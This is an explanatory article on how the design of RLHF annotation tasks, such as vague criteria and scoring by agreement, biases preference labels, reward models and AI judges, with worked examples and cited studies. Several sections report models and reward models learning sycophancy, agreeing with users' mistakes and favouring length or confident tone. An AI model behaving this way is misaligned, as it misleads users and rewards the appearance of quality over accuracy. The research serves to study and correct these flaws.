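# How annotation task design biases human judgements used to train AI: unclear criteria, demographic cues and scoring by agreement

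## How annotators' judgements become training data

Companies that build chatbots and other language models train them in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but it can also reproduce anything in the collection, including abuse and errors. Later stages train it towards answers that people find helpful and harmless. For this, the developer needs to know which answers people think are better, and one way to find out is to pay people to judge them. A person paid to judge or label texts or model responses is called an annotator, though the literature also uses "rater" and "labeller". The requester, who commissions the work, chooses the question, instructions, screen layout, answer options, quality checks and pay before any annotator starts. These choices make up the annotation task design, and they affect what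 annotators answer.

The best-known method for training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's responses. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same item. Third, a second model learns from those rankings to score responses. Fourth, the language model trains to produce responses that score well.

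### From a click to a trained model

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked annotators to compare two AI responses to the question "Why do people call Lucifer the morning star?" One explained that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The other stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. One annotator picked the first.

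Annotators often have more than two options. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic, like others, then reduced each answer to a binary label before training, marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. As a result, a clear preference and a very slight one get the same label. The label is also relative, so the chosen response may be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

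If five annotators compare a pair of responses and four choose the first, the developer can record only the majority choice or keep the 80% share. In many projects, developers collect only one judgement per pair, assuming that errors will cancel out across many different pairs.

The labels then go to a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to predict which response annotators would prefer. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single number. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out, most reward models use a formula known as Bradley–Terry, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

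P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.73. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choice more probable, by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores reflect only which responses people chose over which others.

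In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No human looks at most of these responses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train directly on the labelled pairs of responses, but they depend on the same labels.

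### Which errors average out

The kind of error matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer A to B, but annotators accidentally record the opposite choice in one judgement in five. The share for A falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is still a majority. The reward model learns a smaller gap between A and B, 0.75 instead of 1.39, but it still favours A, and more data will make that preference clearer.

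Suppose annotators tend to prefer long answers, and answer B is longer than answer A. If they judged only on merit, 55% would choose A, but because B is longer, only 40% do. Collecting ten times as many judgements gives a more precise estimate of 40%. The reward model cannot detect that length was the reason, and if the same thing happens across many pairs, it learns to reward length itself.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, present a formal argument about one possible cause of bias, strain on annotators during stressful work. They offer no new data to test this hypothesis, but the mathematics applies to any cause. Averaging reduces errors that are independent and centred on the true preference, as it does other noise, but errors that lean in one direction remain even if the annotators never influence each other. If the errors are also correlated,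 each extra annotator adds less information than if the errors were independent.

Reward models can tolerate some random labelling error, but it still weakens them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter language model stayed competitive with one trained on clean data when 25% of its labels were randomly corrupted, but learned essentially nothing from fully random labels. Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a public dataset and measured the average gap between their scores. The gap halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on test pairs, the usual check, barely reflects this effect. With 10% of pairs swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

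Wu also varied which pairs contained errors. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference reversed 23% of the small model's preferences, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest difference reversed 40%. Real annotators presumably err most on close pairs, so swapping pairs uniformly at random overstates how well training copes with human mistakes.

A shared bias can also grow during training. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and annotators choose agreement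 over correction in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing responses score alike and all corrections score alike, the odds of agreement in the reward model are 1.5 to 1. With β at 5, training turns the model's even odds into 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so a 60% preference in the labels produces a model that agrees with the mistake about 88% of the time.

Those numbers are an illustration, but Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Selection therefore strengthens a bias towards agreement where the reward model has learned one,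 and a preference for the truth where it has learned that instead. Because the test measured rewards and not annotators' judgements, the link to annotators depends on the mathematics and on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

### Where AI judges and written criteria come in

By 2026, human judgements are only part of the comparison data used to train AI. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a 2026 course on post-training, puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more and that of an AI-generated one at under a cent, and describes AI feedback as having become the default. Leading laboratories still buy human comparisons and treat them as a competitive advantage, but nobody outside the laboratories knows the proportions of human and AI data they use. Some research favours sending the hard pairs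 to people and the rest to a model.

AI feedback needs written criteria. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model picks whichever of two responses fits them better. A rubric is a narrower scoring guide, usually written for a single prompt. In Lambert's example, about a museum exhibit, the rubric has a hard rule that the answer must include exactly five distinct artefacts and a softer principle that it should use engaging language. An AI judge (a language model that evaluates responses) checks the response against each item, and the total score becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training this way outperformed training on an AI judge's overall ratings.

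Developers also combine human comparisons, rubrics and AI judges. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics, which an AI judge then applies. Rubrics from its best models matched the human choice on about 65% of held-out pairs. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance, which suggests that a criterion may be explicit and still miss what annotators cared about.

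The wording of a task still matters when a model replaces the annotator. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges the same items under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After subtracting the disagreement that appears when a judge sees the identical prompt twice, they found that rewording reduced matching verdicts by an average of 18 per hundred when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, about 6 when they checked facts, and 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, the task nearest to RLHF. Once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, the last figure did not clearly exceed the threshold of 2 they had set for a meaningful effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording changed the majority verdict on several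 items, though it tested only ten questions and two judges.

An AI judge may also fail to respond to a change that should alter its verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the medical answer being judged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was a small model, well behind current ones, and a second small model wrote the reversed criteria, perhaps not always well, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. They do show that an AI judge may not apply a criterion even when it is written down.

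Lambert reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI data is consistent but has high bias. Because noise and bias affect training differently, AI data is not automatically safer just because it is cheaper. Human data is not guaranteed to have low bias either.

### What annotators bring and what the task adds

Some bias comes from annotators' political views, tastes in prose and gaps in knowledge, which would affect their judgements on any task. Other bias comes from the design of the task, and would change if the same people saw a different question, screen or pay rule. In principle, researchers can separate the two by giving different people the same task to measure the effect of the annotators, and by randomly assigning similar people to two versions of a task to measure the effect of the design.

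Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show that the same annotator can give very different ratings to prompts with the same meaning. They used a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and picked out pairs that meant the same thing in different words. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent annotators.

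This inconsistency did not look random either. The more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful, and removing the highly inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These were ratings of single prompts, so the percentages do not apply directly to pairwise comparisons.

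In practice the two kinds of bias mix. Annotators may prefer responses that confirm their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this does the most damage when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because someone who wrote a mistaken belief into the prompt then judges the responses to it. Giving the two jobs to different people might reduce the bias in the labels without changing anyone's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test this idea, but it shows how a requester who cannot change annotators can still try to reduce the effect of their biases.

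Three features of the task matter most here. The first is unclear criteria, where annotators are told to choose the better response but not what "better" means. The second is demographic cues, which are information in the task that indicates or evokes the race, gender, age or other group of the person being judged or of the annotator. Most experiments on these cues involve labelling toxic language. The third is scoring by agreement, where the requester evaluates or pays annotators according to how often their answers match each other's. Much of the evidence on this comes from game theory and general crowd work. Neither body of work settles how these features affect people's comparisons of AI responses.

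### Percentage agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item. The simplest measure is a percentage. Suppose two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of responses, with these invented results:

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| First annotator chose B | 18 | 12 | 30 |
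| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 52 + 12 = 64 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.64. Agreement can be this low in real data. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a public Anthropic dataset 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

But two people who never read the responses would also agree fairly often. Each annotator in the table chose A 70 times. If they had done so at random, both would choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa, a family of agreement statistics, subtracts this. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

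kappa = (0.64 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two annotators' judgements have much less in common than "64% agreement" suggests. If each had chosen A and B equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 64% would have given a kappa of 0.28. Related statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two annotators.

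Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance. If two annotators always pick the longer response, and the longer responses are split evenly between A and B, their kappa is a perfect 1.

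## What an instruction to choose the better response leaves open

Two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake if nobody has told them which criteria to use. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how annotators disagree over length with a pair of responses from a public dataset. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste.

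An instruction to choose the better response doesn't settle this case. The annotator may not know which qualities count, including whether brevity does. If brevity and thoroughness both count, the annotator still needs to know how much extra detail would justify another 300 words. The annotator also needs to know whose standard to apply: their own, the likely view of the person buying the necklace, or the house style of the company that built the chatbot.

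An instruction is underspecified when it has several reasonable readings that give different answers on the same item. This depends on the items as much as the wording, so "Choose the better response" would work well enough if one of the two responses were gibberish.

### How each gap can change the answer

Suppose an annotator scores two responses out of five on three qualities, with these invented results:

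| | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Response Y | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

With equal weights, Y wins by 11 to 10. If accuracy counts double, X wins by 15 to 13. More generally, if accuracy has weight w and the other two qualities each have weight 1, X scores 5w + 5 and Y scores 2w + 9, so X wins whenever w is above 4/3.

The choice also depends on which qualities the annotator scores. An annotator who doesn't think tone is part of the job gets a total of 7 for each response and has no basis for choosing between them. The scores also depend on whose standard the annotator applies. Suppose the annotator finds Y's tone more pleasant, but the company prefers a plainer style and would give X a 4 for tone and Y a 3. By the company's standard, with equal weights, X wins by 11 to 10.

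People rarely add up scores like this, but annotators can see the same strengths and faults in two responses and still choose differently. If half the annotators in a large pool weigh the qualities equally and half count accuracy double, their choices split evenly, as they would if everyone chose at random. The reward model then learns that X and Y are equally good, although every annotator thinks one is better.

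### Other reasons annotators disagree

An unclear prompt can cause a similar split. One user in Zhang and colleagues' data typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command line and asked what to do next. Even with every quality defined, annotators would have to guess which response the user wanted. Such prompts are fairly common. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its contractors marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

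Annotators who understand both the prompt and the instruction can still disagree because their tastes or values differ. For example, one user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and two annotators could each enjoy a different version. Asking them which version keeps closer to Carroll's rhythm might get them to agree, but they would no longer be judging which response is better overall.

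Careless annotators who click at random will often change their answer when they see the same pair again, while those who have settled on one reading of a vague instruction will usually give the same answer.

These causes overlap in practice, so separating them means changing one thing at a time. If clarifying the instruction makes annotators agree more, the instruction was at least part of the problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, gives a hint of how much this can matter. The researchers had set the standard themselves, yet they agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion may have clarified what they were looking for, but it may also have made it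 awkward to keep disagreeing, so this is weak evidence.

### What requesters have told annotators

Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators a fairly full list of criteria. A good summary captures the essence of the post, reads clearly, gets the facts right, serves the same purpose as the post, is short and matches the post's style. Criteria near the top of the list generally carried more weight, but there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off, and annotators were to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. They were to judge summaries by the researchers' own view of what was good. The researchers call the choice between length and coverage "arbitrary", and when they moved on to news articles, they wanted less weight on flowing sentences.

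Two years later, the InstructGPT annotators read that their job was to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne quotes this line and argues that an annotator would probably not know from it whether to follow company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. In another passage Coyne quotes, Ouyang and colleagues say that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and took questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so an annotator who didn't ask would have had to guess.

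Anthropic deliberately did the opposite in the same year. In *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues explain that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They wanted to test training techniques, not define the words. Annotators largely had to decide for themselves which qualities mattered, how to weigh them against each other and what standard to apply.

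*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and specified little else. It told annotators to watch for unfinished sentences, responses that only promise to do the task, and responses that turn into an unrequested conversation between a human and an AI. They could do light research on an unfamiliar topic or skip it. Accuracy doesn't appear as a criterion, so an annotator could prefer an appealing but false answer on a familiar topic without breaking any rule. Lambert adapted part of the text from OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, but changed the standard for "helpful" from the researchers' preferences to the annotator's own. Researchers call relying on annotators' own standards descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a standard that the requester has written down.

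A more recent set of instructions is far longer than these older ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published the guidelines behind a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. The guidelines define five ratings, each from 1 to 5, for correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. When annotators compare two responses, overall helpfulness takes priority, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally affect the choice only when the responses are otherwise equal.

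Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England and gets both details right. Annotators should prefer the response naming Spain, even though it has more mistakes, because the user mainly asked about the winner. If a prompt is ambiguous, annotators should generally favour a response that addresses the ambiguity.

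Even these guidelines leave a lot open. Overall helpfulness comes first and includes all the other qualities, plus any the list has missed, so the annotator still decides how to weigh a lapse in clarity against a factual slip. Small differences can come down to personal preference. Annotators also skip any prompt that asks for unsafe content, so they seldom have to choose between a helpful answer and a harmless one, the trade-off at the centre of Anthropic's project. The final dataset has very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying judgements and pairs with large disagreements, so the figure is little evidence of how well the instruction worked.

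Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that adding principles may help with pairs of responses that previously seemed evenly matched, but is also likely to create more conflicts between principles. Making each principle more specific can reduce these conflicts, but may leave more pairs to which no principle applies.

### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, so deciding whose standard to apply involves more than choosing between the annotator and the company.

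In extension, annotators stand in for the designers and try to answer as the designers would. The designers can overrule any answer they dislike.

Annotators who give evidence may know something the designers don't, such as whether a drug dose is correct or what a community believes. Designers can still disagree, but they would be irrational to ignore good evidence.

Annotators with authority decide the matter. The developer has a reason to follow their answer because of who they are, even if it thinks the answer is mistaken, much as people have a reason to follow a legislature's vote. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this authority. A group might have it if the group were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to accept its decisions.

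Coyne worries that an unclear instruction leaves each annotator to pick a role, so the labels mix answers to different questions. He calls this fragmentation. Suppose a user asks for a verse from a well-known song, the model quotes it, offensive words included, and annotators are asked "Is this response harmful?" One annotator knows that the company would never want this in its product and answers yes. Another considers whether anyone is worse off for reading a verse they asked for, and answers no. A third isn't personally bothered but thinks most people would be, and answers yes. A fourth believes that adults should be able to get this from a chatbot, and answers no.

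All four annotators might agree about the company's policy, the effects on the reader and the public's likely reaction. Their answers differ because they interpreted the question differently. The developer records that 50% of annotators found the response harmful, but that figure doesn't measure the probability that the response does harm, the share of the public who would object or whether the response complies with company policy, and adding more annotators would not change this.

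Different wording would steer annotators towards one role. For extension, Coyne suggests asking "Which best fits company policy?", and for authority, asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sought evidence about other people by showing three annotators 150 pairs of responses and asking how many people out of ten would prefer each response. An annotator who prefers response A can still answer that only two in ten would agree. Padmakumar and colleagues report that this gave more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preferences, but they give no figures for the comparison.

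Mixed roles matter only where the annotators' different questions have different answers. All four annotators would presumably call working instructions for a nerve agent harmful. The roles can also coincide, as Coyne accepts. If the designers simply want the model to respect community standards, an annotator standing in for them has to report on the community's views. Nearly all annotators may also fall back on their own opinion when an instruction is vague, in which case they would at least be answering the same question, even if it was not the one the requester had in mind. Coyne suggests that mixed roles may partly explain the low agreement in many datasets, but he has no experimental evidence and calls for research on how instructions affect annotators.

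Coyne proposes collecting different kinds of judgement separately. Designers could set the style, a sample of the community could judge offensiveness, people with relevant knowledge could check facts, and a representative body could decide how a model handles political controversy. He acknowledges that somebody must then decide how much each judgement counts, so the trade-offs return at a later stage.

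### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. They left out pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and in 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better than the other.

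The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and three of them then assigned causes to 50 more from each. A single disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
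| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "task underspecification" for unclear prompts, which are a separate matter from underspecified instructions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The table gives some support for the claim about mistakes, since most disagreements had nothing to do with errors in the responses. The claim about preferences is less well supported. Two people who disagree about a 356-word answer may have different tastes, but they may also be guessing differently about what the requester wants. A rule like NVIDIA's later one, which uses length mostly to break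 ties, might lead them to agree. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare different instructions, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes of the disagreements, with a kappa of about 0.6.

Ordinary reward models are poor at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Those that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two scores could flag the contested pairs. On MultiPref, the standard model's result was 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each response, instead of a single number, reached 0.62. Some disagreement is therefore predictable from the text,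 but a model that gives each response only one score cannot represent it.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often a set of written principles determines which of two responses is better. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, from a separate project. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged which response in each pair fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. If one response is "Take an aspirin" and the other is "See a doctor", helpfulness may favour the aspirin while a principle of referring people to experts favours the doctor. The annotator then has discretion over which principle should take priority. Annotators also have discretion when no principle favours either response.

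Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, and found that the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. More surprisingly, when the principles did not conflict and at least one favoured a response, human annotators still chose the other response in 28.9% of pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

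Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, at least for the Anthropic data. Anthropic had left the annotators to use their own judgement, and they were not working from those 21 principles. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle that favours a response and twenty that are neutral. The consensus is GPT-4o's, so part of the human figure is probably disagreement with GPT-4o. When tested as an annotator, GPT-4o departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time on the Anthropic data, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The result is stronger evidence that a written list of principles would have changed many labels than that annotators chose without reasons.

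The models also did not reliably learn how annotators had used their discretion. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles, for both people and models, by how often each one took priority when it conflicted with another. Two reward models that they trained on the Anthropic data put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. For a Llama language model, the figure was 69% before reinforcement learning with such a reward model and 71% afterwards. The researchers tested the language model by asking it to choose between responses, and the responses it writes might follow a different order.

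### When open instructions make sense

Bai and colleagues explained why they left their annotators so free in a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. Another argument for this freedom is that no requester can list every relevant quality in advance. Annotators using their own judgement can mark down a condescending response even if the requester never thought of condescension.

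Condorcet's jury theorem shows how majority voting can make judgements more accurate, provided that being right means the same thing for every annotator. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five annotators is right about 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. But there is no right answer to which of responses X and Y is better until somebody chooses the qualities, weights and standard. Until then, a large majority would only show which interpretation of the instruction was most common among the annotators.

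The theorem also requires several judgements of the same pair, which many projects don't collect. For pairs with three judgements, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer raised annotators' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Projects that instead pool single judgements of different pairs also mix different readings of the instruction.

Diversity among annotators is most useful when the requester wants to find out what people like. An open question like Lambert's suits this, because defining "better" would decide part of the answer in advance. The annotators then need to resemble the people whose preferences matter, and the developer needs to keep a record of how their answers divided, since a majority vote discards the minority's view. For a question about a drug dose, one annotator with medical training is more useful than a diverse group without it.

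Leaving "better" undefined is easier to defend for the aim Bai and colleagues gave their project than it is in general. If researchers only want to know whether a training method can pick up human preferences, it doesn't much matter which preferences those are. It matters more once other people use the labels to train their own models. Padmakumar and colleagues report that by 2024 the Anthropic data was one of four datasets used to train the most downloaded reward model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

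## What annotators rely on when no criterion is given

Annotators who are told only to choose the better response apply an implicit criterion, a standard of their own that they may not notice they are using. It may be a good one, as when a nurse comparing two answers about a child's fever looks first for dangerous advice, as she probably will. But the task also favours criteria that are quick to apply, because some differences between responses take a second to see and others take ten minutes to check.

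An annotator can see at a glance that one response is longer, has headings or sounds confident. Checking whether its dates are right means looking them up, and an annotator paid a fixed amount per item earns less per hour by doing so. If nothing else quickly separates the two responses, the annotator may choose based on length, formatting or tone. That choice looks the same in the training data as one based on accuracy.

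In one pair from Anthropic's public dataset, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response recommended a large bed and some toys. The annotator preferred the other, which suggested that the user talk to the dog and let it explain what it needs. Perhaps the annotator misclicked, misread or enjoyed the joke. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports this example and had three new annotators judge 160 pairs from the dataset. Like the original annotators, they had no strict definition of "better", but they explained their choices and could rate both responses as good or both as bad.

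When these annotators disagreed, the most common reasons were that they applied different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), used different criteria (29%) or faced a question that was a matter of taste (28%). When most of them called both responses bad, the main reasons were that both made harmful suggestions (39%) or both were wrong or irrelevant (36%). The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so Yeh and colleagues infer that they had to choose arbitrarily or on trivial details. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the original annotators' reasons.

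Asking annotators for their reasons is of limited help. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated responses from 21 models. Participants also reported how much each of seven qualities, such as factuality and fluency, had mattered to their choice. These importance ratings were more closely related to how well participants thought the response had done on those qualities than to any feature the researchers could measure in the text. Someone who reports choosing the more helpful response may be describing their impression accurately without knowing that the response's length or layout helped create it.

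### Overall scores and specific errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults a score given without set criteria reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some by people. Two groups of crowdworkers, with no members in common, judged the texts. One group rated each text from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important". The other marked whether it contained any of ten errors, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual mistakes and unfaithfulness (misrepresenting information in the request).

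The researchers then predicted the first group's scores from the second group's error marks using Lasso regression, a statistical method that drops weak predictors. The weight on each error is the expected fall in the overall score when a response contains that error. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual mistakes and unfaithfulness had much smaller ones. Four errors had no weight, but they were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of responses, so this doesn't mean that people ignore harmful content or bad grammar.

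The small weight on factual mistakes could mean that annotators don't much mind false statements, or that they mind but don't notice them. The regression can't be used to determine which, because crowdworkers also marked the errors. Their chance-corrected agreement was lower for factual mistakes (0.64) than for refusals (0.94). An error that people detect unreliably gets a smaller weight even if it matters a lot to them.

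The pay suggests that annotators would have missed many errors. They earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of responses and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical annotator spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair and less than three minutes checking one, even though the instructions for checking asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

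Annotators didn't answer separate questions fully independently either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these misplaced responses as having more factual mistakes and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once annotators had decided a response was bad, they seem to have been more likely to find other faults in it.

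### Confident answers and missed mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. The crowdworkers marked errors as before. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rate. These are the percentages of responses with factual mistakes, leaving out refusals:

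| Style of response | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three response styles for accuracy in exactly the wrong order. They reported the fewest mistakes in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. They reported mistakes at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary responses and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet the crowdworkers reported the most mistakes in them.

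The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on 300 checks, or about 60 for each of the experiment's five styles. With so few, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. But crowdworkers and researchers differed by 22 percentage points on assertive responses, which is too large a gap for a few doubtful cases to explain.

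This can fairly be called a bias because the question was about facts, and an annotator's taste doesn't affect whether a statement is false.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine which influences the other. Good responses may simply sound more assertive.

The models in this study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, are long out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The finding about annotators may well have held up better, since it concerns how people react to a confident tone. More recent tests have covered other features of style.

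### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A response with more jargon may also be longer or better informed, so comparing existing responses would not have isolated any one feature. A language model therefore rewrote each response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should have appeared in both.

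For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose it (+0.36). Across all features, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

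Structure was the exception, since people preferred lists about as strongly as the reward models did. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

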